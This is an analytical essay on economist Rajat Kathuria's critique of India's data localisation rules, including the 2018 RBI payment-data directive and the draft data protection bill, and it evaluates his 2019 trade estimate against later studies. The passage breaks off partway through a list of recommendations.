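# Rajat Kathuria on data localisation and India's personal data protection law

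## Kathuria's starting point and the rules of 2018

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country, or a limit on sending it abroad. India has long had such rules for particular records. The Public Records Act of 1993 restricts the transfer of government records out of the country, and telecoms operators must store and process subscriber information locally (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, ordered payment companies to store their data only in India. In July an expert committee proposed a broader rule, that organisations handling any kind of personal data should keep at least a copy there. Rajat Kathuria, an Indian economist, asked what both measures would cost and whether they would achieve what the authorities wanted.

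Kathuria came to data policy from telecoms. He worked on tariffs, interconnection charges and licensing at the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India during its first eight years, 1998 to 2006, according to the profile *Rajat Kathuria* by ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank. He headed the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a New Delhi think tank, from September 2012 to March 2021, according to its page *Dr. Rajat Kathuria*. He is now at Shiv Nadar University. While at ICRIER, he wrote a newspaper column on the RBI's order with Gangesh Varma, a consultant there. In November 2019 he wrote a much longer report with Varma, Mansi Kedia and Kaushambi Bagchi. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body, sponsored the report.

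### Hard localisation and mirroring

Suppose somebody pays by card in a Mumbai shop, and the card network's computers in Singapore check and approve the payment. Under hard localisation, the network may keep the record of that payment only in India, so it has to delete any copy in Singapore. Under mirroring, which is milder, the network must keep a copy in India but may also keep and use one in Singapore, for instance to compare the payment with card use in other countries.

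Kathuria, Kedia and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Implications of Cross-Border Data Flows*, use "localisation" broadly, for any measures "that encumber the transfer of data across national borders". They classify these measures using a scheme by the economist Martina Ferracane, which separates strict restrictions from conditional ones. Strict restrictions range from a duty to store data locally to an outright ban on transferring it. Conditional restrictions let data leave if the receiving country, or the company that holds the data, meets certain requirements. They surveyed national laws and found that conditional restrictions were the most common kind. Few countries had strict storage requirements, and those that did usually confined them to one type of data, as Australia does with electronic health records.

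Kathuria and his co-authors define localisation broadly. They point out that a country can localise data without saying so, if its conditions for transfer are so demanding that nobody can practically meet them. Because the definition is so broad, an argument against hard localisation does not necessarily apply to every rule it covers, and the 2018 measures differed a good deal in strictness.

### Data as an economic resource

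The 2019 report begins with the economics of information. Following Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's book *Information Rules*, it describes information as expensive to produce but almost free to copy. It adds that distance hardly affects the cost of moving digital goods. A record of a card payment, unlike a barrel of oil, can therefore be used in Mumbai and Singapore at the same time.

They attribute the value of personal data to analysis, and cite work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Heekyung Kim that found higher output and productivity in businesses that base their decisions on data. Firms collect personal data to learn what customers prefer, then use it to cut costs and aim products at particular buyers. If the value lies in analysis, the cost of a localisation rule should depend less on copying the data than on the extra servers and, under hard localisation, the loss of the chance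 to analyse Indian records together with foreign ones.

They also treat data as an input to trade, in goods as much as in services. They give the example of the mining company Rio Tinto, which operates in 40 countries and uses real-time data to establish the size, location and quality of ore. A rule that hinders such flows can then count as a non-tariff barrier, which is a measure other than a customs duty that makes trade more expensive. They cite a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that data flows contributed $2.8 trillion to world output in 2014. That figure covers all data flows, so it doesn't measure how much any one storage rule would take away. They try to come closer to measuring that effect with their own estimate for India's trade.

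Supporters of localisation also start from the premise that data is valuable, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Kathuria and his co-authors report the view of Anita Gurumurthy, Amrita Vasudevan and Nandini Chami that corporations of the global North build their "digital intelligence" on data collected from the South, and that developing countries should therefore intervene in favour of local platforms. They also note a government committee's suggestion that data stored in India, once anonymised, could help Indian start-ups build artificial intelligence. The two sides disagree about who ends up with the value of data and whether moving the servers would change that. The 2019 report mentions data ownership as a concern raised by large-scale collection, but its authors restrict themselves to economic effects and decline to give a verdict on localisation as a whole.

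### The privacy judgment and the RBI directive

When these arguments began, Indian law on personal data consisted mainly of rules issued in 2011 under the Information Technology Act, which made companies liable to pay compensation for negligent security. The push for a fuller law came partly from a 2012 case that challenged Aadhaar, the government's biometric identification system, as a violation of privacy. In August 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right, part of the right to life and personal liberty under Article 21 of the constitution. PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018*, a briefing on the draft law that followed, reports two points from the ruling that bear on localisation: the judges counted control over personal data as an essential part of the right to privacy, and they allowed the state to infringe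 that right only under a law, for a larger public purpose, and by means necessary and proportionate to that purpose.

The government had set up a committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, in July 2017 to draft a data protection law. The RBI acted without waiting for the committee. In its *Statement on Developmental and Regulatory Policies* (2018), issued on 5 April, the bank said that only some payment operators stored their data in India, partly or completely. It wanted "unfettered access to all payment data for supervisory purposes" and also mentioned reducing the risk of data breaches.

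The Reserve Bank of India issued the order itself, *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), the next day. Operators had to keep "the entire data relating to payment systems operated by them" in India only, including the full end-to-end details of each transaction. If a payment had a foreign leg, they could also store data on that leg in the foreign country. The bank gave them six months to comply, with a compliance report due by 15 October 2018 and an approved audit by the end of the year.

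The RBI directive did not specify whether a company could still process payments abroad, as Scroll.in's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India* pointed out when the RBI clarified the rule in June 2019. Companies had by then spent more than a year planning without an answer. The clarification, a set of questions and answers also titled *Storage of Payment System Data* (2019), allowed foreign processing but required the company to delete the data abroad and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours of processing, whichever is earlier. In the Mumbai example, the company may approve the payment in Singapore but must delete the record there by the next day. If the cardholder later disputes the charge, staff abroad can consult the record held in India. The rule thus imposes hard localisation on storage but does not restrict where payments are processed.

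### "Walking the digital financial tightrope"

*Walking the digital financial tightrope* (Varma and Kathuria, 2018) appeared in the *Business Standard* on 11 April 2018, five days after the directive. The column begins with demonetisation in November 2016, when the government cancelled 86 per cent of the currency in circulation. This pushed many Indians towards mobile wallets and other digital payments, and Varma and Kathuria thought it only a matter of time before the RBI issued rules for them. They accepted the aim of safety and called the RBI's logic "impeccable", but complained that it had not explained how storing data in India would make it safer, particularly when the country had no strong framework for governing data in general.

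Their first reason is that data is vulnerable wherever it is stored. Recent breaches had hit both India and the United States, so keeping data in either country had not made it safe. They concede that local storage makes data easier for investigators to reach, because getting evidence from another country involves a famously cumbersome procedure. But they argue that this helps little unless a law specifies who must disclose data, to which authority and under what conditions. A regulator could instead place duties on the company that collects, processes or stores the data and let the data move freely.

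The RBI had promised "the best global standards", and Varma and Kathuria doubted that localisation was one. They write that some governments defend localisation on national security grounds, while in many democracies such requirements grow out of privacy, and they give the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an example. The column is imprecise here, because the GDPR sets conditions for sending data abroad but does not require local storage, as the 2019 report correctly says. A better example is the card industry's own security standard, which they credit with reducing fraud. They also mention the long dispute between the United States government and Microsoft, which Congress had just ended by passing the CLOUD Act. They cite it only to show that countries were going different ways, but the Act also supports their preference for regulating companies, since it lets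 American authorities demand data from a provider under their jurisdiction wherever the data is stored.

The economic part of the column is mostly questions. Varma and Kathuria asked whether the order was protectionism in favour of operators that already stored their data in India. The RBI's list had more than 80 payment operators, and they suggested mapping where each kept its data. This would show who stood to lose and could reveal any bias towards domestic firms. Large companies could probably absorb the expense, but smaller ones might not, which could make the market less competitive. Other countries might respond with their own storage rules, raising costs for Indian firms operating abroad. They also asked whether anyone had done a cost-benefit analysis, and whether the order was the best way to audit the sector.

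They also found it unclear whether the order covered ordinary banks, or payment apps such as Google Tez and WhatsApp Pay that ran on India's shared payment networks. They were right to ask about banks, because the directive's application to all banks operating in India was not stated plainly until the 2019 clarification. The clarification also made authorised operators responsible for the outside firms they engage to provide payment services.

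The main objection is strong against the claim that local storage prevents breaches, for which the RBI's order offered no evidence, but weaker against the demand for supervisory access. The RBI issued its directive under the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007, so its authority over licensed operators did not depend on a general data law. A supervisor may also reasonably prefer records it can reach directly to records it has to request through a foreign subsidiary. But the 2007 Act did not give a general account of customers' rights once regulators had "unfettered" access to their payments, and the Supreme Court had insisted on necessity and proportionality only the previous August. Varma and Kathuria saw that the RBI had not presented its order as a privacy measure. They ended by asking whether it would fit the law that the Srikrishna Committee was then drafting, which they called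 "the all-important factor now".

### The draft bill of July 2018

The committee delivered its draft Personal Data Protection Bill on 27 July 2018. Section 40 contained the localisation rules, which Inside Privacy's *Bill No. 373 of 2019* (2019) reproduces in a markup of the draft against its successor. Under the mirroring rule, every data fiduciary, the draft's term for the body that decides why and how to process personal data, had to store in India "at least one serving copy of personal data to which this Act applies". The next sub-section imposed hard localisation. The central government would list certain kinds of information as critical personal data, which companies could process only on a server "located in India". The government could exempt other categories from the mirroring rule on grounds of necessity or the state's strategic interests, but not sensitive personal data, a class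 that included passwords, health and biometric data, caste, and religious or political belief.

Financial data was also on the sensitive list, so both the draft and the RBI directive would have applied to the Mumbai card payment. The directive would have barred the network from keeping a second copy in Singapore, while the draft would have allowed one under certain conditions, unless the government declared such data critical.

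Those conditions were in section 41, which NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, reproduces in its summary *Protection of Personal Data Bill, 2018*. A company could send personal data abroad under contract terms or a group-wide scheme that the new Data Protection Authority had approved, or to a country that the government had found to protect data adequately. The Authority could also approve a particular transfer as necessary. Two further clauses listed the individual's consent, or explicit consent for sensitive data, "in addition to" an approved contract or country. But the draft joined all the clauses with "or", so, read literally, the contract alone was enough and the consent clauses had no effect. Even critical data could leave India in some cases, such as a medical emergency. NASSCOM took the draft to mean that all sensitive data had to stay in India with few exceptions,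 but the clauses it reproduces apply that rule only to data the government had notified.

PRS found a similar gap in the phrase "serving copy", which the draft did not define. It could have meant a copy updated in real time or a periodic backup, and the two differ greatly in cost. PRS also reviewed the committee's reasons for local storage, which were quicker access for the police, protection from foreign surveillance and a boost to Indian research in artificial intelligence. It doubted that police access would always be quicker. If a company is registered abroad, two countries' laws can still conflict, and the police may still have to request evidence through a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), the slow formal process that local storage was meant to avoid. Varma and Kathuria had made much the same point about the RBI in April.

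Kathuria and his co-authors had the draft text by the time of their 2019 report, and they judged its definitions so ambiguous that it amounted to a blanket localisation measure. This is only half right, because the duty to keep a copy covered nearly all personal data by design, and no clearer definition would have narrowed it. The ambiguity was a problem in the stricter rule, because the draft gave no criteria for what counted as critical data. The draft also let the government choose when section 40 would take effect, so a company reading it in 2018 could not tell which of its data it would have to hold solely in India, or from when.

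## The 2019 estimate of what data flows add to India's trade

Kathuria and colleagues wanted to know what rules like these would cost the Indian economy as a whole. They lacked the detailed data for each sector and state needed to estimate this directly, so they estimated how much India's foreign trade grows when more data can cross its borders. They used the result as a guide to what the country would lose if a rule restricted those flows.

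They used a gravity model, which economists adapted from Newton's law of attraction in the 1960s. In its simplest form, trade rises with the size of the two economies and falls with the distance between them:

trade between i and j ∝ (GDP of i × GDP of j) ÷ distance between i and j

The formula predicts twice as much trade if the partner's economy is twice as large, and half as much if the partner is twice as far away. Distance stands in for transport costs, but these also depend on infrastructure, so economists often "augment" the model with further variables and use trade records to estimate how much each matters.

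### The equation and its data

The augmented equation in the 2019 report is:

Xᵢₜ = α + β₁ log YPCdifᵢₜ + β₂ log RERᵢₜ + β₃ log IIBᵢₜ + β₄ log Distanceᵢₜ + ε

X is the value of goods traded between India and partner i in year t, for 37 partners from 2014 to 2018. Each β measures how strongly trade responds to one variable, α is a constant, and ε is what the model leaves unexplained.

YPCdif is the difference in income per head between India and the partner. It represents differences in the resources the two countries have for production, and the authors thought its effect could be positive or negative. RER is the real exchange rate, the price of the partner's currency in rupees adjusted for price levels in both countries, so it rises when the rupee weakens in real terms. IIB is international internet bandwidth, the capacity of the internet links between India and the partner, which the authors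 took from the research firm TeleGeography.

The equation uses bandwidth as a proxy for data flows. The authors chose it because it sets the capacity for moving data across the border, and they thought it safe to assume that a consistent rise in capacity reflects a rise in flows. They used goods trade because they had no uniform figures for India's services trade with each partner. They argue that goods trade also depends on data because manufacturers now sell more services with their products and more goods are traded on global e-commerce platforms.

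It is hard to separate cause from effect in this estimate. Trade this year depends on trade last year, because firms tend to keep their suppliers and customers. Bandwidth may increase trade, but telecoms companies also build links to places where trade is already growing. The 2019 estimate uses the Arellano-Bond method, which economists designed for such problems. The method uses earlier values of the variables to isolate the part of today's bandwidth that today's trade could not have caused. For example, bandwidth in 2015 helps to predict bandwidth in 2017 but cannot be a response to an unexpected jump in trade in 2017.

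This works only if nobody expected the jump. Companies plan cables years ahead for the traffic they expect, so earlier bandwidth may already reflect forecasts of later trade. The sample is also small for a method that needs so much data. The 37 partners over five years give at most 185 observations, and using earlier values reduces that number.

Kathuria and colleagues report that all their coefficients were statistically significant. Trade rose with bandwidth, a larger income gap and a weaker rupee, and fell with distance. They plotted the model's errors against its predictions to check for omitted variables. Such a plot can reveal that an equation has the wrong form, but it is a poor test for a missing variable that is correlated with bandwidth.

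### From bandwidth to dollars

The main result is that a 1 per cent increase in bandwidth is associated with US$696.71 million more goods trade for India. Total bandwidth grew by 35 per cent between 2016-17 and 2017-18, which corresponds to about US$24 billion more trade (35 times US$696.71 million). India's trade rose by about US$202 billion over the same period, so the authors attributed roughly 12 per cent of the rise to bandwidth. From 2014 to 2018, bandwidth grew by an average of 62.7 per cent a year. If that rate continued, they expected it to add about US$43 billion to goods trade annually.

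Simple multiplication overstates these totals. When bandwidth enters an equation as a logarithm, each 1 per cent increase has the same effect, but the increases compound, so about 30 of them make a 35 per cent increase and about 49 make 62.7 per cent. Allowing for this reduces the two totals to about US$21 billion and US$34 billion, and the share of trade growth from 12 per cent to about 10 per cent.

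This assumes that trade enters the equation in dollars, as printed. The list of variables labels it "logX", which would mean that trade is in logarithms too. That would hardly change the correction, as the totals would be about US$21 billion and US$35 billion. But it would change what the main result means. Each observation is India's trade with one partner, so a coefficient in dollars would give the extra trade with that partner, and the authors would have had to add up these amounts to get a figure for India. A coefficient in percentages would be easier to apply to India's total trade. Their chapter on the model does not explain the conversion.

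Another problem with the 12 per cent is that the US$24 billion is goods trade, but the authors describe the US$202 billion only as the increase in India's "total volume of trade". If that includes services, they have divided a goods figure by a goods-and-services figure, and bandwidth's share of the growth in goods trade alone would be higher than 12 per cent. The US$43 billion projection is too high, because it relies on the five-year average even though growth in the latest year they cite was only 35 per cent.

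The headline of Srivastava's news story on the report, *Cross-border data flow contributes 35% growth in India's trade growth*, wrongly presented bandwidth growth as a share of trade growth, though the article gave the numbers correctly.

An effect of this size is at least plausible. US$697 million is about 0.13 per cent of the US$535 billion that the authors give for India's overall exports in the previous financial year, and a smaller share of exports and imports together. This is near the low end of the earlier research they review. Vemuri and Siddiqui, for instance, found in 2009 that 10 per cent more internet adoption was associated with 2 per cent more trade between two countries. The estimate does not fit well with the authors' statement that any constraint on data flows would "disproportionately" affect trade, since trade changes by a much smaller percentage than bandwidth.

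### Why bandwidth is a weak stand-in

Bandwidth measures how much data the links can carry, whether or not anybody uses them. In *Information and Communications Technology (ICT) and Trade in Emerging Market Economies*, Liu and Nath (2013) counted international bandwidth as infrastructure, and internet subscriptions and hosts as use. In 2019 there was no established measure of data flows between each pair of countries. *Trade in Data* (2025) describes itself as the first paper to infer such flows from the bandwidth in use on submarine cables.

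Even a measure of use would not show how much the data is worth. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, puts video at about 70 per cent of internet traffic, based on estimates by the equipment maker Cisco. A film takes up far more capacity than a small bank's payment records for a day, but the records may matter much more to trade.

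The figures for individual partners raise a more serious problem. Fourteen of the 37 share no internet bandwidth with India, and zero has no logarithm. The chapter does not say whether the authors dropped these countries, which would leave 23 partners and at most 115 observations, or replaced each zero with a small number, which could make the result depend on the number they picked. An Indian firm can also exchange data with a country to which India has no direct link. As OECD/WTO explain, the internet breaks a file into packets that may travel through several third countries, and companies often keep copies of their data close to their customers. A country where many cables meet will therefore appear to exchange more data with India than it does.

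The printed equation also omits the size of the economies, the central element of a gravity model. The income gap does not replace it, because Luxembourg and the United States are both far richer per head than India but differ enormously in size. Large economies tend to have both more trade and more cables, so the estimated effect of bandwidth may include some of the effect of size. The Arellano-Bond method can reduce this problem, because it relies partly on changes over time. But a partner whose economy is growing quickly will probably increase both its trade and its bandwidth. The equation also has no term for general growth from year to year.

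The largest gap in the estimate is between bandwidth and localisation. Kathuria and colleagues write that a 1 per cent decline in data flows would reduce trade by the same US$696.71 million. But a storage rule need not reduce a cable's capacity or the amount of data that crosses it. Under the RBI directive, the Mumbai payment could still go to Singapore for processing. A mirroring rule could increase traffic, since a company with its main database abroad would have to send a copy to India. In both cases the cost would come from extra servers or lost analysis, which bandwidth does not measure.

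The authors acknowledge part of this. They say that the precise effects will be clear only when the nature and volume of the restrictions in each sector are known, and that not all data crossing the border is the personal or sensitive kind that localisation rules would cover. They add that rules often affect more than their intended targets. These caveats are reasonable, but the estimate is still only evidence that connections matter for trade, and it can't be used to work out the cost of either of the 2018 measures.

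### Would services raise the figure?

Kathuria and colleagues expected a larger effect if they could include services, especially those delivered online across borders. Later research mostly supports them. *Internet and Services Trade* (2025), a gravity study of more than 100 countries, finds that a 10 per cent increase in internet users in the importing country raises services trade by about 7 per cent, with only modest effects on goods trade. Herman similarly concludes in *Trade, Policy, and Economic Development*, a US International Trade Commission paper, that the internet is beneficial for goods trade but critical for services trade.

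The evidence is mixed, however. OECD/WTO estimated how trade responds to the share of people online in the less connected country of each pair. A 1 per cent rise in that share was associated with 0.53 per cent more trade in services that firms can deliver digitally and 0.75 per cent more trade in computer and communications goods. The study found no statistically significant effect on trade in computer and communications services. All three studies measure people's access to the internet, so none of them shows what the 2019 bandwidth figure would have been with services included. But they suggest that the 2019 estimate omits an important part of the trade most exposed to data rules.

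### Estimates that start from the rules

*Data Localisation* (2020), by the Indian research and advocacy group CUTS International, covers that part. It also uses an augmented gravity model, but applies it to India's exports of digital services to 27 countries over six years. Instead of bandwidth, it uses a variable that combines how restrictive India's data policies and the importing country's are. It found that exports were higher where restrictions were lower.

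They then worked out seven scenarios by changing countries' positions in a ranking of data policies. For "soft" restrictions they moved a country to the European Union's position, and for "hard" ones to that of Vietnam, whose 2018 cybersecurity law they read as requiring companies to store and process personal data locally. In the mildest scenario, India adopts soft restrictions alone. In the most severe, all its trading partners retaliate with hard ones. Digital services exports fall by 10 to 19 per cent across the seven scenarios. Using a separate model that linked each 1 per cent change in these exports to a 0.02 per cent change in GDP, they projected a GDP loss of 0.2 to 0.34 per cent, or US$9 billion to US$17 billion when measured against the government's target of a US$5 trillion economy by 2025.

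This model is closer to the policy question than the 2019 estimate because it includes a measure of the rules themselves. But that measure is a place in a ranking, which is a crude description of a law. The soft scenario copies the GDPR, which has no local storage rule, and neither scenario matches the Indian draft's mix of mirroring and hard localisation. The higher losses also depend on retaliation, which the researchers assumed. Deccan Chronicle's *Data curbs can cost India up to $17 bn by 2025* later attributed the same GDP figures to the UN's trade body. Because they match so exactly, they are probably the CUTS figures repeated and shouldn't count as a second estimate.

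OECD/WTO separate storage rules from bans on transfer. They began with a gravity model of trade and an index of barriers to digital services, and controlled for everything particular to each exporting or importing country, in each sector and year. This takes care of the missing term for economic size. They combined the results with a questionnaire in which businesses estimated the cost of data rules, and fed both into a model of the world economy. On average, firms expected a duty to keep a local copy to add 16 per cent to their data management costs. With a ban on transfers as well, the figure was around 55 per cent. The simulations gave these changes for the world:

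| If every economy… | Exports | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| removed its localisation rules | +0.26% | +0.18% |
| required local copies in all sectors but allowed transfers | +0.19% | +0.04% |
| required local storage and banned transfers in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.95% | −0.56% |
| did the same in all sectors | −8.49% | −4.63% |

The second row shows a small gain because some countries already have stricter rules and would be relaxing them. High-income economies, for which a local copy would mostly be a new burden, lose about 0.1 per cent of GDP. In their executive summary, however, OECD/WTO describe this scenario as a loss of less than 0.1 per cent.

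OECD/WTO also allow for a benefit that the two Indian studies leave out, which is that customers may buy more from foreign firms they trust with their data. In the model, global GDP falls by 0.91 per cent if there are no rules on data transfers and rises by 1.77 per cent if every country adopts rules that permit transfers with safeguards. The estimates of this trust effect and of storage costs depend heavily on the questionnaire, which only 85 businesses completed, most of them large and 25 of them in Japan. OECD/WTO present the scenarios as hypothetical and do not claim to measure precisely the effect of current rules. They publish the results by region and income group, so there is no separate figure for India.

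The difference between storage and transfer rules is so large that it still suggests the mirroring rule in the 2018 draft would have cost India's economy fairly little. The greater risk lay in hard localisation, whose cost would have depended on how much data the government declared critical.

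## What firms reported and what the authors recommended

Kathuria and colleagues interviewed fifteen companies at length and surveyed 225 businesses, because a national trade figure cannot show which companies would bear the costs of a storage rule or what those costs would be for. They used the answers to test the main arguments for localisation and to support nine recommendations to the government.

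### The fifteen companies

The fifteen companies, which the authors did not name, all relied on the internet to deliver their services. They were a mix of Indian firms working only in India, Indian firms with business abroad, and foreign firms operating in India and elsewhere. They ranged from two-year-old start-ups with ten employees to companies with more than 10,000. Seven were in financial services, which the authors concentrated on because the RBI directive was already in force, while the 2018 draft bill was still a proposal.

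Most small and medium-sized Indian firms that operated only in India reported at most a one-time cost of moving their data. One financial company moved its data from a cloud service in Singapore to a data centre in Mumbai after the directive. Another deleted personal data immediately after using it, so it had almost nothing to localise. The smaller firms had more reason to worry about quality. A food and lifestyle company still storing data in Singapore found that its cloud provider offered more services there than in India. If moving raised its costs, its business partners would probably bear most of the increase, because competition made it hard to charge consumers more.

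Several companies had already moved their data to India because they expected a law to require it, so the draft rules were causing some costs before Parliament had passed anything.

Global payment companies faced a different problem, because they ran one worldwide system and the directive required them to remove Indian records from it and maintain a separate system for India. For as long as the rule lasted, they would have to repeat each improvement to the global system in the Indian one, with extra expense and some delay. The companies told the authors that they would comply anyway, because the Indian market was so large. But Arindrajit Basu, in *India's engagement with global trade regimes on cross-border data flows*, records that in 2021 the RBI barred Mastercard, American Express and Diners Club from issuing cards because they had not met its storage rules.

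The payment companies also feared that they would catch less fraud. Detection systems compare each payment with patterns in earlier ones, and a criminal method that appears in one country may soon appear in another. Because a card network had to delete Indian records from its Singapore system within a day, that system could not build a history of Indian payments. A separate Indian system could keep that history, but it would not hold the foreign records.

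The fear of weaker fraud detection is reasonable, but the estimate of its effect is unreliable. In their summary of the interviews, the authors write that weaker detection could lead to "a ten-fold increase in fraud losses in India". This is an interview claim, and the chapter gives no current level of losses, time period or calculation to support it. By November 2019, a year had passed since the RBI's compliance deadline, so actual fraud figures would have been a better test, but the chapter has none.

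The authors also rated each company's opportunity cost, meaning what it loses by not keeping its data where it would otherwise choose. The ratings run from low to high without amounts of money, and some are hard to follow. They list a foreign consumer electronics company among the four that reported the most significant effects, but also write that a consumer electronics company, apparently the same one, expected no effect because banks and card companies stored its payment data. It may have been worried about other data.

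### The survey of 225 firms

The survey also covered manufacturers and traditional service firms. The authors collected answers over two months in six large cities. IT and telecoms firms made up 44 per cent of the sample, and banking, finance and insurance firms 10 per cent. The median firm had 200 employees. Only 3 per cent of the firms were in Mumbai, India's financial capital. This is a weakness because the strictest existing rule applied to payments.

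Of the 225 firms, 102 sent data across borders. Eighty of these sent up to 30 per cent of their data abroad, and most firms said personal data made up less than 10 per cent of the cross-border flow. Many firms also had little data to move, since 60 per cent of the sample kept all their data in a single type of location, and 89 per cent of those used their own servers in India.

The authors asked firms what three data localisation rules would cost them. All three required local storage, but one allowed free transfer abroad, another allowed transfer only to countries with recognised privacy standards, and the strictest banned transfer abroad. The authors received estimates from 186 firms and describe these figures as "largely speculative in nature". Firms that reported an increase in computing and data management costs put it at around 10 per cent. Some firms, especially groups with offices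 both in India and abroad, expected a larger increase under a complete ban. Others expected no change, and some expected to save money because Indian cloud services were cheaper, though not as good.

A 10 per cent increase in data management costs is small for most of these firms, because data management made up only about 1 per cent of their total costs on average. The increase would add roughly 0.1 per cent to total costs, not counting any effect on other computing costs. The businesses that the OECD and WTO later questioned expected larger increases, especially under a ban on transfers. The Indian estimates may be lower because so many of the firms already stored their data in India.

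A hundred firms expected localisation to raise costs for their customers, many of them headquartered in India. Separately, 32 per cent said other countries' data rules already affected them. Most of these were Indian firms with international operations, and the authors conclude that retaliation against India could do real damage. The answers show that Indian firms are exposed to foreign rules, but some firms were probably counting ordinary privacy law rather than storage requirements, since they named the European Union and the United Kingdom alongside China.

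Kathuria and colleagues acknowledge that neither their interviews nor their survey had a large enough sample for robust conclusions. They kept the survey double-blind to encourage foreign firms to take part, but failed to attract a wide range of them. The survey may therefore understate the total cost, because the interviews suggest that large foreign companies would pay the most. However, the companies interviewed had a reason to overstate their costs.

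The sponsor, the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), had a similar interest because it represents internet businesses, many of which would have to comply with localisation rules. The authors also cite a 2016 IAMAI paper to support the claim that localisation shields domestic firms from competition and harms them in the long run. ICRIER states that the opinions are the authors' alone, that its dealings with sponsors were "open, honest and independent", and that it refuses corporate funding for research outside its own agenda. The authors did publish answers that were awkward for opponents of localisation, including those from firms that expected to gain from it. The sponsorship is a better reason to treat unsupported claims, such as the ten-fold increase, with caution than to dismiss the whole study.

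### Police access to data

India made more requests for user data to Facebook, Google and Twitter in the first half of 2018 than any country except the United States. Much of the data the police want is about Indians and was collected in India, but is stored under another country's law. To get it, the police often have to make a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT). Carnegie Endowment's *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?* (2021) puts the average wait at ten months. Supporters of localisation can fairly object to the police waiting that long for evidence of a crime committed in India.

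Kathuria and colleagues reply, much as PRS did, that moving the servers would not end the wait. The American Electronic Communications Privacy Act prevents American providers from giving the content of messages to foreign police unless the request comes through an MLAT or a similar arrangement. An American company that gave messages from its app directly to the police in Delhi would break this law even if the app's servers were in Mumbai. The authors conclude that India needs agreements with other governments.

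The Carnegie Endowment came to much the same view by scoring different policies, with half the weight on how quickly the police would get data. Strict localisation did not improve speed, for the same reason. Light restrictions combined with international agreements scored highest. The existing combination of free data flows and slow MLATs scored lowest, so the argument against localisation does not justify keeping the current system. Kathuria and colleagues agree, and call the MLAT system "broken".

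Their reply is weaker against the RBI. The American law they cite protects the content of communications, and a licensed payment operator already has to answer to the RBI. Here the authors rely on the payment companies' point that the RBI already regulates the banks, which hold the same transaction data. This is only partly convincing, since each bank has data on its own customers' payments, while a card network has data on payments across many banks. One company offered to send regulators copies of its data regularly, which would meet most of the supervisory need without requiring the company to delete anything abroad.

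### Privacy and foreign surveillance

In his 2019 newspaper column *Data in the digital era is power and wealth*, the strategist Brahma Chellaney argued that a few American companies hold intimate profiles of people worldwide, including Indians. Edward Snowden's disclosures had shown that American intelligence agencies could access such data. Chellaney compared this "data imperialism" to European colonialism and thought India should not have to trust the companies to behave well. He wanted local storage, strong privacy rights, and limits on how companies process and share data.

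Most of the companies that Kathuria and colleagues interviewed thought the location of data made no difference to privacy. They often mentioned the GDPR, which has no local storage rule. The authors also cite other researchers' warnings that localisation could make data less safe. It concentrates records in one place and prevents "sharding", which splits a database among servers around the world so that no single part is enough to identify a person. Localisation could also make it easier for the Indian government to watch its citizens.

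The companies' opinion doesn't count for much here, because Chellaney distrusts them. The legal argument is better. The CLOUD Act also covers an American company's servers in Mumbai, so local storage alone would not keep Indian data from American authorities. The Carnegie Endowment also found that localisation would neither prevent foreign surveillance nor help India enforce its data protection law.

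However, the GDPR example supports only half of the reply. Basu explains that the European Union tries to stop personal data from going to countries that do not protect it equally well, so European lawmakers evidently think the destination matters. Chellaney's concern is thus a good reason for conditions on transfer, but a much weaker one for hard localisation.

### Domestic industry

The economic case for localisation has gained official support since 2019. In its 2024 chapter *Open Economy Digitilisation*, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) called for "pro-active policy support to data localisation". It reported that India's data centre capacity had doubled from 521 megawatts in 2020 to 1,048 in 2023. It expected annual investment to reach US$5 billion by 2025 and to create demand for Indian construction, electrical and IT services. The RBI has also opened its own data centre in Bhubaneswar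 for critical payment systems, according to Webindia123's *RBI's new data centre to strengthen India's critical payment infrastructure* (2026).

These figures do not show how much localisation contributed to the growth. The Reserve Bank of India attributes the growth to localisation, rising internet use, demand for cloud computing and government digital programmes. The bank's new centre is for its own systems, and it could have built one without imposing any rule on private companies. The bank wants more localisation, but the 2024 chapter also cites research in which a rise of 0.1 in an OECD index of barriers to digital trade increases trade costs by 15.4 per cent.

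Kathuria and colleagues doubted that forcing firms to build data centres in India would be worth the money. Power was expensive there, and a data centre needs few people once it is running. A planned centre in Gujarat with 1,080 racks of equipment required a staff of twelve. Amazon and Google were already opening centres in India to serve a growing market. The Gujarat example is fair evidence against expecting many permanent jobs, but it leaves out the construction and supply work that the RBI emphasises.

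The authors go too far when they call the belief that domestic companies would benefit "simply not correct". Some local firms in their own survey expected to become more competitive. The authors explain that these firms would gain because their foreign rivals' costs would rise, not because they would become more efficient. This is a good reason not to count their gain as a gain for India, whose consumers might pay more. But the firms would still benefit, and the evidence supports only the claim that many other domestic companies would not.

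The Carnegie Endowment was more favourable to local storage on this point. It scored policies for their effect on economic growth and gave the highest score to a rule that required storage in India but allowed processing anywhere. The result depends heavily on the weights, because two possible benefits, more demand for local goods and services and an advantage for Indian firms, made up 74 per cent of the score. Lost business and retaliation made up the rest. Carnegie also warned that the benefit would shrink if India had to import what the new data centres needed. Neither study measured whether a storage rule builds a stronger industry over time.

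### The nine recommendations

Two of the recommendations are about access to data held abroad. Kathuria and colleagues want India to reform the mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) system and negotiate data transfer arrangements, with mirroring of selected datasets as a further option. They also want regulators to sign agreements with their foreign counterparts on access and monitoring, though they admit that little is known about how well the Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) existing agreements work. Any such agreement would have to be reciprocal. Under the RBI's 2019 clarification, a company needs the bank's approval before it shares Indian payment data with a foreign regulator.

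One model they recommended was the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from the European Union to the United States. The EU's highest court soon struck it down, in July 2020, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Agreements can be a better remedy than localisation, but they can also be hard to keep in place.

Five more recommendations deal with how the government makes rules:

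- avoid overlap between rules for particular sectors and the general data protection law;
- consult openly, which the authors say the RBI did not do before its directive;
- carry out regulatory impact assessments and security audits before adopting a policy;
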